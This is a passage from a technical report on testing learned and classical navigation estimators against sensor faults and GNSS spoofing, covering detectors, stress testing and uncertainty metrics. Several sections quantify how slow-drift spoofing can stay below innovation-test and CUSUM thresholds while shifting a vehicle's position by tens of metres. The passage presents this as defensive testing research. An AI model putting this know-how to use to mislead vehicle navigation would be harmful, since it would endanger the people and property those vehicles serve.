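Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the estimator. For each batch of training data, the program computes the most harmful change it can find, then adjusts the network to produce the correct state from the altered measurements. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) describes an early related method, in which an estimator learns to move corrupted measurements back to combinations that the physics allows. In one example, two readings together must always give a point on a circle. From the pair alone, the estimator can recognise false readings only if their point lies off the circle.

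The cost is easy to see in the example filter, where the only thing to train is the gain. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the original gain and for gains close to the best under a Euclidean budget of 2 m and of 10 m, against an adversary who sees the noise:

| Gain | No attack | Budget 2 m | Budget 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.26 m | 2.15 m | 6.06 m |
| 0.27 | 1.36 m | 2.04 m | 5.10 m |
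| 0.10 | 2.18 m | 2.56 m | 4.24 m |

Training for the small budget raises the ordinary error by 10 cm and lowers the error under attack by 11 cm. Training for the large budget cuts the worst error by 30 per cent but raises the ordinary error by more than 70 per cent. It also makes the filter worse under the small attack than it would be without this training. The budget used in training should therefore reflect the faults the designer expects.

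A filter trained this way can also help against non-adversarial disturbances. Zhang, Lee and colleagues simulated a sensor whose error followed a slow sine wave of amplitude 1. Their robust filter had a much lower error than the ordinary Kalman filter, and a slightly lower error than a classical compromise design that they had tuned specifically for this drift. Over ten measurements, the norm of the drift was about three times the training budget, so the filter helped even against errors larger than those it had trained on. Without the drift, the ordinary filter was the most accurate, as expected.

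In large networks, the effect of adversarial training on ordinary error is less predictable. Anand and Pappas's training made ordinary errors 6 per cent worse on the traffic data but 31 per cent better on river flow and 3 per cent better on US births. They attribute a similar improvement on electricity data to reduced overfitting. That is plausible, but if so, lower errors under attack are weak evidence of robustness. On river flow, the error under attack fell from 12.1 to 10.1 because the network's ordinary forecasts improved. The network also became more sensitive to the attack, which added 2.8 to the ordinary error, up from 1.4. A fair comparison would give the original network the same amount of extra training on unaltered data, then attack both networks with a stronger search than the one used in training.

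Training an estimator against one sensor's faults can also make it depend more on another sensor. The robust gain of 0.10 protects the example filter by giving less weight to GNSS, so the filter relies more on the IMU. If the IMU overstates each second's motion by 0.5 m, the error settles at 0.75 m with the original gain and at 4.5 m with the robust gain.

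## Testing false satellite positions in closed loop

Limiting how far each false fix can be from the true position is a poor way to describe spoofing, because a spoofer can use any distance as long as the estimator keeps accepting the fixes. Suppose false fixes start 2.6 m ahead of the example vehicle and move about another metre ahead every second. After 30 s they are about 32 m off. A limit of 5 m per fix excludes this attack. Raising the limit to 33 m includes it, but also includes an immediate jump of 33 m, which the simplest gate rejects.

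*Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021) makes the general argument that when a system's state carries over from one step to the next, an effective and undetected attack has to evolve with it. The false part of the measurements may then grow without bound, so methods that assume a bounded disturbance don't cover such attacks. A better test limits the perturbation to what a detector would accept.

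Ma and colleagues' test of collision warnings combines the two kinds of limit. The adversary could change only the camera's measurements, and only by a limited amount, and the altered distances and speeds had to stay within plausible ranges. The warning light also had to stay as it was until the chosen moment. The attack produced the wrong warning when the adversary planned 25 steps (1.25 s) ahead but failed without planning, so a test that optimised each measurement separately would have missed the weakness.

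### Innovation tests and a slow drift

The single-sample test squares the innovation and divides it by its expected variance. For several measurements at once, the formula is

$$q_t=\nu_t^\top S_t^{-1}\nu_t$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $q_t$ exceeds a threshold. For the example filter, $q_t$ is the squared number of standard deviations, so the three-standard-deviation gate has a threshold of 9. A windowed test adds up the last $\ell$ values:

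$$w_t=\sum_{i=t-\ell+1}^{t} q_i$$

If the filter's models are right, $w_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p\ell$ degrees of freedom, where $p$ is the number of quantities measured at each step. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses this distribution to choose a threshold for any desired false-alarm rate. In the example, the sum over 30 GNSS fixes averages 30 and exceeds 53.7 in 0.5 per cent of windows.

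If false fixes keep the average innovation at one standard deviation, 2.58 m, with the ordinary noise on top, each update moves the estimate by an average of 0.4 × 2.58 = 1.03 m, which adds up to 31 m after 30 updates. The single-sample gate rejects each fix with a probability of only 2.3 per cent, and about half of all 30-second runs contain no rejection. The windowed test detects the false fixes in about two runs out of three, but by then the estimate is already 31 m off. Each $q_t$ now averages 2, one from the noise and one from the offset, so the sum averages 60, although it varies enough between runs to stay below the threshold of 53.7 in the remaining third.

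Squaring the innovations discards their sign, which is the most useful clue here. Over 30 updates, the average of the unsquared innovations would be 5.5 times its standard error, and a test on that average would detect more than 99 per cent of the runs at the same false-alarm rate. But with a slower drift, where the average innovation is only 0.2 standard deviations, the estimate moves 6 m in 30 s and the averaging test detects only about 4 per cent of the runs.

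Tunga and colleagues consider a more capable adversary, who knows both the genuine measurement and the filter's prediction. This adversary can cancel the noise and hold the innovation at exactly the value that a detector just tolerates. They compare the two tests above with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which adds $q_t-b$ at each step, returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For the example filter, the largest steady innovations that raise no alarm are these:

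| Detector | Innovation | Shift per update | Shift after 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample, threshold 9 | 7.75 m | 3.1 m | 93 m |
| Sum over 30 updates, threshold 53.7 | 3.45 m | 1.4 m | 41 m |
| CUSUM, $b=1$ | 2.58 m | 1.0 m | 31 m |

Tunga and colleagues also find that a longer window constrains the adversary more, and that the windowed test approaches CUSUM as the window grows. Their formula for a steady attack divides by the window length instead of its square root, so it understates the damage, but correcting it does not change the ranking. All three detectors in the table ignore the sign of the innovation. A test that averaged the signed innovations would quickly detect these steady attacks. The choice of detector affects the result so much that a tester should use the detectors the vehicle will carry.

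### When an undetected error can grow without limit

The motion model determines whether the error stops growing. Tunga and colleagues show that a steady undetected attack causes a bounded error if the system's own dynamics are stable, meaning that any disturbance fades. If the example filter's state lost a tenth of any shift each second and the gain stayed at 0.4, the one-standard-deviation attack would level off at about 10 m. But nothing in a vehicle's motion pulls a wrong position estimate back to the right one, so the shift grows by another metre each second for as long as the attack lasts. In a filter that also estimates velocity, a steady innovation changes the velocity estimate at every update too, so the position error grows roughly with the square of time.

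Khazraei and colleagues take from earlier work the general condition under which the undetected error can grow without limit in a linear system with a Kalman filter. In this report's notation, let $v$ be a direction in which the motion model $F$ is unstable. The vector $Hv$ describes how an error in that direction appears in each sensor. The undetected error can grow without limit if and only if, for some such $v$, the error appears only in sensors that the adversary controls. A single sensor outside the adversary's control that responds to $v$ prevents this, because the growing error eventually becomes visible there. Position is a borderline case because a position error neither grows nor fades by itself, but the steady push in the example shows that it can still grow without limit.

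A camera that recognises known landmarks can reveal an error in absolute position, but a second IMU cannot, because it measures only motion. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) show a similar limitation in a group of simulated drones that measure the distances between one another. If false signals shift every drone's GNSS position by the same amount and in the same direction, the distances still agree with the reported positions. Park and Yoo tested two existing detectors that rely on such comparisons and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives an attacked run a higher score than a clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

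Park and Yoo then gave half the drones an independent position reference. At drifts of 5 cm/s and above, the AUROC rose to 1.00. In a test with eight drones, the program also estimated the positions of those without a reference, with a median error of 0.39 m, while their GNSS positions were about 10 m off. But a reference that drifts can hide a slow attack. The slowest detectable drift is $2\gamma/(1-t_s/T)$ plus an allowance for noise, where the reference drifts at up to $\gamma$ and the attack starts at time $t_s$ in a run of length $T$. With $\gamma$ at 1 cm/s and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, the formula gives about 2.7 cm/s before noise, which added another 1.3 cm/s in their simulations.

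Khazraei and colleagues also describe an attack that no test on the innovations alone could detect in the example filter. The adversary replaces each fix with the filter's own prediction plus invented noise of the expected size. The innovations then have exactly their normal statistics, but the filter receives no information about where the vehicle is, so its position error grows, with a standard deviation of about 8 m after 30 s and nearly 90 m after an hour. The adversary can't steer this error, and it grows more slowly than the error from the deliberate drift.

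### How steering changes the result

In log replay, a test on recorded data, the vehicle's path is fixed. In a closed loop, the controller steers by the estimate, so changes in the estimate affect the vehicle's real motion. Suppose the example vehicle is commanded to stay at the 100 m mark while the one-standard-deviation attack pushes its estimate forwards. The controller backs the vehicle up, and after 30 s the estimate is still about 100 m but the vehicle is near 69 m. In a replay of the same attack, the vehicle would remain at 100 m and the estimate would be 131 m, which an operator could easily recognise as wrong.

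The estimation error is 31 m in both cases. The IMU measures the backward motion, so the true and estimated positions move together. For a linear filter with a fixed gain, closed-loop testing therefore does not change the measured error, but it shows whether the vehicle hits something. A learned estimator can behave differently, because the new motion and surroundings change the network's inputs. Replay may keep those inputs close to the training data, but in closed loop an early error can take the vehicle into situations missing from that data.

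Park and Yoo demonstrated the hidden displacement with the ArduPilot autopilot in a simulator. As they increased the false offset, one drone moved 1.10, 3.38 and then 5.62 m from its intended position while its telemetry showed no displacement. In the eight-drone test, a drift of 20 cm/s moved the whole group about 10 m, and no built-in autopilot alarm went off in any of the 20 runs.

The autopilots' innovations did contain evidence of the attack. Park and Yoo later ran a separate monitor over smoothed innovations from the simulated flights, and it flagged all 20 attacked runs at every drift rate from 2 to 20 cm/s. It also flagged one of the clean runs, but there were only ten, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain. At 0.5 cm/s it flagged one attacked run in ten, the same rate as on clean runs. A drift that slow takes 33 minutes to reach 10 m, which is longer than many small drones can fly.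 It could still matter for a ship or a car.

Ending the attack abruptly did trigger the built-in alarm, because the first genuine fix was far from the estimate. A run that stops while the false signals are still present would not show this alarm.

### A search for harmful and inconspicuous errors

Panda tested what such errors do to a drone steered by a learned navigation policy. In the simulation, a quadrotor flies to a goal among moving obstacles. An extended Kalman filter estimates the drone's state from IMU accelerations and GNSS positions. The policy is a network that receives the estimated velocity, the direction and distance to the goal, and the relative position and velocity of the nearest obstacle, and outputs a velocity command. Panda first trained the network to imitate a classical obstacle-avoidance program, then let it learn by trial and error in 6,000 simulated flights.

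The adversary in this test is a formula that turns flight data into a bounded shift of each GNSS position. A search program adjusts the formula's parameters to reduce the policy's expected reward as much as possible while triggering the single-sample innovation test as rarely as possible. Testing each set of parameters requires many simulated flights, so Panda used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next set. The program keeps every set that no other set beats on both objectives. It then reruns these sets over more flights, since some may have done well by luck.

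About 98 per cent of missions succeeded without an attack, but only 28 to 29 per cent did under the two attacks that Panda selected from the search. The median collision rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 70 and 72 per cent, so collisions accounted for nearly all the failures. The attacks were also hard to detect. Four detectors that examined short windows of innovations, including the single-sample and CUSUM tests, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. Detectors trained on normal flight data did little better. Two recurrent networks raised an alarm in about 10 to 15 per cent of the attacked flights, and a simpler classifier did so in about 20 per cent.

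Panda compared these attacks with three conventional ones. Two of them shifted the positions in a sine wave and reduced mission success to 59 and 67 per cent, and the innovation detectors detected them almost perfectly. The third, an additive attack, reduced success to 45 per cent and was fairly hard to detect from the innovations, although the recurrent networks raised an alarm in 30 to 40 per cent of the flights it affected. An attack made without the search could therefore cause most of the fall in mission success, but the search found attacks that did more harm and set off fewer alarms.

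Panda does not report how often the trained detectors raise an alarm on unattacked flights, so an alarm rate of 10 to 15 per cent might be no better than chance. The paper also gives neither the limit on the position shift nor the resulting estimation error in metres. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the filter was far off or the policy reacted badly to small errors, and the two problems need different remedies. The accompanying theorem doesn't settle which happened. It proves that, under certain conditions, some small shift lowers the expected reward while staying within the detection limit, but it does not give the size of the reduction.

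Panda also found that the average reward over a whole flight under attack was lower than the policy's trained network predicted, which could serve as a warning sign, although single steps looked much the same as in normal flights. The calculation uses the true distance to obstacles, which a real drone under attack may not know.

This study uses a classical estimator and a learned policy. The results show that a filter can pass its innovation test while the vehicle crashes, and a learned estimator could have the same problem. They don't show whether a learned estimator is more or less vulnerable to spoofing. False fixes can also change a learned gain, which could make the damage larger or smaller. At a gain of 0.7, for example, the one-standard-deviation attack would move the estimate 54 m in 30 updates instead of 31 m.

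Repeating Panda's test with KalmanNet would require a different detection limit, because KalmanNet doesn't compute the innovation covariance $S$. With estimators that learn their covariance, an attack may also change the limit. If false fixes made such an estimator output four times the usual innovation variance, its three-standard-deviation gate would widen from 7.75 to 15.5 m. A fairer comparison would use the same separate monitor for every estimator, such as a classical filter running on the same measurements. It would also need a new search for attacks on each estimator, since an attack optimised against an extended Kalman filter may be weak against KalmanNet.

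### Adaptive stress testing

Panda's search looks for harmful errors that a detector would accept. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. If $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(a_t)$ its probability under an assumed model, the program solves

$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(a_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

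A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and scores higher for likely ones that lead to a failure. It needs only a simulator, not access to the system's internal workings. Lee applied it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide.

The assumed probabilities largely determine which failures the method finds. With independent Gaussian noise on each fix, the most likely noise sequence that causes a given estimation error is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, so without a gate the search on the example filter would return the decaying pattern from the worst-case calculation. To shift the estimate by 10 m, the pattern needs a norm of 20 m, and its last fix produces an innovation of 10 m. If the simulator includes the three-standard-deviation gate, the filter rejects that fix and the search must find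 another sequence. A slow drift of 30 m is almost impossible under this noise model, even though a spoofer could produce it. To include spoofing, the tester must assign drifts their own probability.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to a learned estimator in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, though it uses a camera instead of GNSS. Their network estimates an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a taxiway from one image per second, and a simple rule turns these estimates into rudder commands. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft stayed within about 1 m of the centreline after 20 s. They then ran the stress test, which altered the brightness of the image pixels within a small limit, and counted a deviation of more than 10 m as a failure.

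For each image, a verification program calculated the alteration that changed the network's output most in a chosen direction, so the search had to choose only the direction and strength at each step, not a value for every pixel. With alterations limited to 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure, but with a limit of 0.028 it found one after 26 steps. At 0.035, pushing the aircraft steadily in one direction was not enough to take it off the taxiway, so the search turned it right and then sharply left. When Julian and colleagues replaced the calculated alterations with the most disruptive of 5,000 random ones per image, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

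The failures occurred because the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues applied the same strategy from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed at such a gap. Log replay could not have revealed this sequence, because each new image depended on how the previous wrong estimates had moved the aircraft.

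However, the search did not always find the most likely failure. At the 0.035 limit, Julian and colleagues first allowed two possible alterations per image, full strength in either direction, and found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. They then allowed six, including the original two, so the first failure was still available. The search missed it, and the best failure it found was far less likely, with a log-likelihood of −250. "Most likely failure" should therefore mean the most likely one found.

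A search can also miss failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that a program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only harmless ones. Many versions of the search avoid this by adding a reward for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Using Go-Explore, they found failures without this extra reward in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. As with gradient attacks, finding no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the number of failures a search finds is a poor guide to how often they would occur in use.

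Lee's paper also describes a differential version, which searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This would suit a comparison of learned and classical estimators. The tester could search for the most likely disturbance that makes a vehicle crash with the learned estimator but not with the classical one, then for the most likely one that makes it crash only with the classical estimator. Searching in only one direction would make the targeted estimator look worse.

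## Measuring error, stated uncertainty and recovery

Most published tests give each estimator one average error, usually the root-mean-square error (RMSE). An average over a long run can hide a short failure almost completely. Suppose the example filter runs for an hour and loses GNSS for 30 s along the way. With a leftover accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s², its error grows to 22.5 m, and the first returning fix removes most of it. The RMSE then depends on which stretch the tester scores:

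| Stretch scored | RMSE |
|---|---|
| the 30 s outage alone | 10 m |
| a ten-minute run containing it | 2.6 m |
| a one-hour run containing it | 1.6 m |
| a one-hour run with no outage | 1.3 m |

Percentiles also barely reflect the outage. It fills less than 1 per cent of the hour, so the 95th percentile error stays at about 2.5 m and the 99th rises only from 3.3 to 3.6 m. The maximum reflects the 22.5 m error, but it depends on a single moment and grows with the length of the test. Without any fault, the example filter's largest error is roughly 4.5 m in an hour and 6 m in a hundred hours. The error at the end of the outage measures drift most directly, but not whether the filter recovers.

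An average can also mix two kinds of behaviour. Ko and Shafieezadeh simulated a radar tracking a manoeuvring target, with large false reflections, called glint, in a tenth of the measurements. They then split the position RMSE by type of measurement:

| Estimator | All steps | Clean steps | Glint steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone, no filter | 122.0 m | 51.8 m | 354.7 m |
| Classical (unscented) Kalman filter | 92.3 m | 89.5 m | 114.6 m |
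| KalmanNet | 122.5 m | 52.8 m | 355.0 m |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 76.2 m | 74.2 m | 92.9 m |

KalmanNet was a third worse than the classical filter overall, but 41 per cent better on clean steps and three times worse on corrupted ones. Its errors nearly matched those of the raw radar, so it had learned to follow the radar almost completely. The overall ranking depends on how many faults the tester injects. If the errors on clean and corrupted steps stayed the same, KalmanNet would have had the lower overall RMSE with glint in fewer than about 4 per cent of the measurements.

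Scores also depend on which updates they cover. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) computes RMSE over only the last 15 of 60 updates but scores the covariance over the whole run. A filter that started badly and then settled could do well on RMSE and poorly on the covariance score.

### Divergence, recovery and detection

The divergence rate is the share of runs in which the error exceeds a set limit and doesn't return below it. It depends on the limit and on when the run stops. Suppose the example filter uses its three-standard-deviation gate and the noise in the fixes is ignored. After a 26 s outage, the error is 16.9 m and the gate accepts innovations up to 17.3 m, so the filter accepts the first fix, which cuts the error to about 2 m. After 27 s, the error is 18.2 m and the gate's limit is 17.6 m. The filter rejects that fix and every later one, because the error now grows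 by more than a metre each second while the gate widens by less than 0.3 m. One extra second of outage therefore turns a quick recovery into divergence, but the two cases would score almost equally if the runs ended with the outage.

Recovery time should be defined so that a brief drop in error doesn't count as recovery. For example, it could be the time from the first healthy fix until the error has stayed below 5 m for ten seconds. Runs that never recover have no recovery time, and leaving them out of the average favors estimators that diverge more often. Results should therefore include both the average recovery time and the share of runs that recovered.

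Time to detect a fault has the same weakness. If all fixes suddenly shift by 10 m, the example filter's gate rejects the first shifted fix in 81 per cent of runs. If that fix gets through, the estimate moves towards it and the next innovation is smaller, so the chance of detection falls to 25 per cent on the second fix and 5 per cent on the third. The average delay for detected faults is under a tenth of a second, but this average excludes the roughly 13 per cent of faults that go undetected for the first few seconds and probably for much longer. The false-alarm rate also matters, because a detector that always raises an alarm has no delay. This gate rejects a healthy fix about once every six minutes.

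### Comparing errors with the stated uncertainty

Consistency means that the actual errors agree with the stated covariance. The usual measure is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

$$\mathrm{NEES}_t=(x_t-\hat x_t)^\top P_t^{-1}(x_t-\hat x_t)$$

For a correct filter with Gaussian errors, the NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of states, so its average is $n$. The equivalent for innovations is the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which is the $q_t$ of the single-sample spoofing test. Its average is the number of measured quantities. An average above the expected value means that the filter is overconfident, and one below it means that the filter overstates its uncertainty. Some authors divide the NEES by $n$, so that the target is 1 for any number of states.

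With $N$ independent runs, the average NEES at one moment should lie between

$$\frac{\chi^2_{Nn,\,\alpha/2}}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\chi^2_{Nn,\,1-\alpha/2}}{N}$$

in a share $1-\alpha$ of tests. For the example's single state, the 95 per cent limits are 0.001 and 5.02 for one run, and 0.74 and 1.30 for 100 runs. Successive seconds of one run don't count as independent runs. In the example filter each error keeps 0.6 of the previous one, so 100 seconds carry about as much information about the variance as 47 independent runs. Innovations of a correct filter are independent, so a tester can average the NIS over time without this correction.

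During an outage, the example filter adds 1.07 m² of variance each second but knows nothing of the accelerometer bias. The last column below assumes that the random errors have exactly the stated size and counts how often the true position lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the estimate:

| Outage | Stated standard deviation | Error from the bias | NEES from the bias alone | True position inside the 95% bounds |
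|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.003 | 95% |
| 10 s | 3.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 | 89% |
| 20 s | 4.8 m | 10 m | 4.4 | 45% |
| 30 s | 5.8 m | 22.5 m | 15 | 3% |
| 60 s | 8.1 m | 90 m | 123 | 0% |

After 30 s, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is about 15 instead of the expected 1, and a single run is enough to detect the defect. After 2 s, an NEES test would need about a million runs to detect the same defect, because squaring discards the sign of the error. A test on the average signed error would need about 1,400 runs.

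A vehicle can compute the NIS in service because the calculation does not need the true path, but it cannot do so while fixes are missing, because there are no innovations. The NIS can also return to normal while the estimate is still wrong. This happens after the lasting 20 m jump in the fixes described earlier, when the NEES settles near 250.

An average NEES close to its target is weak evidence on its own, because periods when the covariance is too small can offset periods when it is too large. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* tests a learned filter that tracks other road users in recorded traffic. For position on the nuScenes dataset, the median NEES was 0.44, below the expected 1.39, so the typical covariance was too large. The mean was 4.53 after the highest 5 per cent of values were excluded. A correct filter would average 1.68 with the same trimming and 2 without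 it, so a minority of errors were far larger than the covariance implied. The excluded values are the most likely to contain failures.

A tester cannot always fix overconfidence by increasing one noise setting. The drone tracker in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) had an average NEES of 23.29, where a consistent filter would average 4, and no single choice of measurement noise made it consistent. The causes were correlations that its filter did not model and occasional very large errors in direction.

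### How a learned estimator can obtain a covariance

KalmanNet's training penalises only the squared error of the state, so nothing in it teaches the network how large that error is likely to be. One remedy is to propagate a covariance alongside the estimate and train it with the Gaussian likelihood. Mortada and colleagues do this with a loss that, for a single state, is

$$\frac{(x-\hat x)^2}{P}+\ln P$$

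A small $P$ makes the first term large, and a large $P$ raises the second. In the earlier example with doubled GNSS noise, the true error variance was 4.6 m² and the filter reported 1.6 m². The average loss is 3.35 at $P=1.6$, 2.53 at $P=4.6$ and 3.06 at $P=16$, so training pushes the covariance towards the true error variance.

Cohen and Klein chose a riskier objective for their drone smoother. Their loss penalises the sum of the stated variances, which rewards a smaller covariance whether or not the errors shrink too. They report a covariance reduction of typically 70 to 85 per cent as an improvement, but the mean squared position error fell by only 31 and 45 per cent on the two test flights. If the position variances shrank as much as the total, the normalised squared error at least roughly doubled. That would be harmless if the original filter greatly overstated its uncertainty, but their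 two scores, RMSE and covariance reduction, don't show whether it did.

Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, build the safeguard into the equations. Their network corrects $C$, the covariance between the state and the measurement, and $L$, the square root of the measurement noise covariance. The filter then computes the innovation covariance and the gain from both. For one state and one measurement,

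$$S=\frac{C^2}{P^-}+L^2,\qquad K=\frac{C}{S}$$

The example filter has $C=2.67$ and $L=2$, which gives the usual $S=6.67$ and $K=0.4$. Raising $C$ also raises $S$, and no value of $C$ can push the gain above 0.41 unless the network also lowers $L$. Kim and colleagues prove that a correction, measured in standard deviations of the prediction, cannot exceed the innovation, measured in its own standard deviations. The covariance is always mathematically valid, but it may be inaccurate because a badly trained network can still misjudge $L$.

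Another approach runs many versions of the network and uses the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty. An ensemble trains the versions separately, while Bayesian KalmanNet creates them from one network by randomly switching off parts of it on each pass. But networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Suppose five versions of the example filter start from the same correct prediction, with gains between 0.35 and 0.45, and receive a fix that is 20 m off. Their estimates are 7 to 9 m wrong, but the standard deviation of those estimates is only 0.8 m.

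Conformal prediction corrects an estimator's error bounds without changing the estimator. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, apply it to Kalman-type filters. In the simplest version, the tester runs the filter on $n$ calibration runs with known true states, divides each error by the stated standard deviation, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the value at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ becomes the multiplier for the new bounds. With 99 runs and a target of 95 per cent, that is the 95th smallest value. The method does not require Gaussian errors or a correct filter model.

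The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of fault breaks this condition. If the tester calibrates the example filter on 2 s outages, the multiplier is near 1.96, and after a 30 s outage the bounds contain the true position about 3 per cent of the time. Calibrating on 30 s outages with the same bias gives a multiplier of 5.5 and bounds of ±32 m that achieve the stated coverage. Some conformal methods adjust during use, but Weisman and colleagues point out that these need the true value after each prediction, and a vehicle never learns its true position. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a change of control policy can invalidate the guarantee by changing the distribution of errors. Bounds calibrated in log replay may therefore fail in closed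 loop.

Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. In a field test on a frozen lake, reported in *Physics-Informed Learning for Robust Acoustic Localization with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), intervals meant to contain 80 per cent of the true values contained 73 per cent. The shortfall was concentrated at one position, where the sensor layout made localisation hardest. A guarantee can apply either to each moment separately or to a whole run. If the errors at 100 moments were independent, 95 per cent bounds at each moment would contain the entire path in only 0.6 per cent of runs. Weisman and colleagues construct the bounds differently for the two cases.

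### Learned covariances under faults

A learned covariance can be very accurate under the noise it was trained on. Mortada and colleagues' filter had an average NEES between 1.9 and 2.2 over a wide range of noise levels, where 2 is expected. The average for an earlier learned filter, Cholesky KalmanNet, ranged from 3.2 to 27 in the same tests.

In a second study, Mortada and colleagues made the standard deviation of the measurement noise jump from 0.35 to 1.75 halfway through each run. They compared a network trained on that same jump with two trained only on constant noise, at a pair of levels either close together or far apart:

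| Filter | NEES shortly before the jump | NEES five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter given the true noise | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter with one fixed noise level | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the jump | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on close constant levels | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Network trained on distant constant levels | 3.2 | 2.8 |

With 1,000 test runs, chance would move these averages by only about 0.06. All three networks lowered their gains after the jump, eventually settling near the optimal ones. But the two trained on constant noise had about 2.5 times the first network's mean squared error just after the jump, and their covariances resembled those from training. Their gains adapted better to the unfamiliar noise than their covariances did, so a low RMSE is poor evidence that the stated uncertainty is still right.

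Ko and Shafieezadeh provide the best evidence from real flights. They trained on ten drone flights, tested on an eleventh, and repeated this until each flight had been the test. The filters received IMU data and velocities derived from the same IMU, with no position fixes:

| Filter | Position RMSE | NEES divided by $n$ | True state inside the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (unscented) Kalman filter | 0.55 m | 20.3 | 2.8% |
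| Bayesian KalmanNet | 0.48 m | 3.3 | 53.9% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 0.43 m | 1.8 | 91.2% |

The RMSE differs by 22 per cent between the first and last rows, while the coverage differs by a factor of more than 30. Part of that gap comes from the classical filter's fixed noise settings, which clearly suited these flights badly. A tuned version would have been a stronger baseline. The test also included no injected faults. In the glint simulation, Bayesian KalmanNet's covariance was too large at first and too small later, whereas Unscented KalmanNet's stayed near the limits with occasional overconfidence. In another simulation with outliers and a sudden change in the system's stiffness, Unscented KalmanNet was moderately overconfident for much of the run.

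A learned filter can be consistent without being trained specifically for consistency. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) describes a filter in which a network sets the covariances for a robot's contacts with its surroundings. In simulated dance movements, the filter was at least as consistent as a version given the true contact states, although its training did not reward consistency. The rest of the filter computed its covariance in the classical way, which probably helped.

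The stated covariance affects accuracy as soon as a gate uses it. Kim and colleagues simulated a small vehicle that measured its distance and direction to three beacons. In a tenth of the steps after the start, they shifted all three directions by 9 to 11 standard deviations. Every filter used the same gate, which should reject 1 per cent of healthy measurements:

| Filter | Faults detected | Healthy measurements rejected | RMSE with the gate |
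|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 93.7% | 2.5% | 0.210 |
| Network that corrects the gain directly | 81.4% | 8.3% | 0.280 |
| Extended Kalman filter, tuned | 83.9% | 3.8% | 0.223 |

All three filters rejected too many healthy measurements, probably because a fault that passed the gate moved the estimate and made the next healthy measurement look wrong. Correcting the gain directly worked worse than using no network. These faults were very large, so the test doesn't show how the filters would handle smaller ones near the gate's limit.

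When a faulty measurement passes the gate, the filter shrinks its covariance as if the measurement were healthy. *A Learning-Based Measurement Validation Approach for Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation Using Kalman Filtering* (2025) shows the effect in 256 simulated flights of drones that measure the distances between one another. An ordinary innovation gate caught 54 per cent of the faulty distances, and the vertical error went well beyond the filter's stated bounds. A small network caught 82 per cent, and the errors mostly stayed within the bounds (both results leave out one extreme run). A recurrent network rejected most measurements, including healthy ones, which made the bounds much wider. Wider bounds can raise coverage without improving the estimate, so a test should report their width too.

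### Alert limit, protection level and integrity risk

Navigation engineers use three quantities to turn stated uncertainty into a pass criterion. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can safely tolerate. The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds this limit without a timely warning. The protection level is an error bound that the system computes as it runs, and the true error should exceed it no more often than the integrity risk allows. When the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system must flag its position as unusable. For satellite-guided aircraft approaches down to 200 feet, the alert limits are 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically, and the permitted risk is two in ten million per approach.

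Suppose the example vehicle has an alert limit of 40 m and a permitted risk of one in ten million for each position estimate. For Gaussian errors, the protection level is then 5.33 standard deviations, or 6.7 m in normal operation. During an outage it rises to 31 m after 30 s and passes 40 m after 52 s, when the system gives its warning. But with the accelerometer bias, the position error passes 40 m after 40 s, so for about 12 s the system reports that the position is safe to use while the error exceeds the alert limit. Even at 30 s, the chance that the error exceeds the protection level is about 7 per cent instead of one in ten million.

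The calculation must also include faults that the gate misses. If one fix in 10,000 carries an error of the most harmful size, keeping the risk from such fixes to one in ten million requires a protection level of about 7.4 m in normal operation. At one fix in 100, the level rises to about 9.4 m. The designer therefore needs the fault rate as well as the covariance, and a test that injects faults at an arbitrary rate doesn't provide the fault rate.

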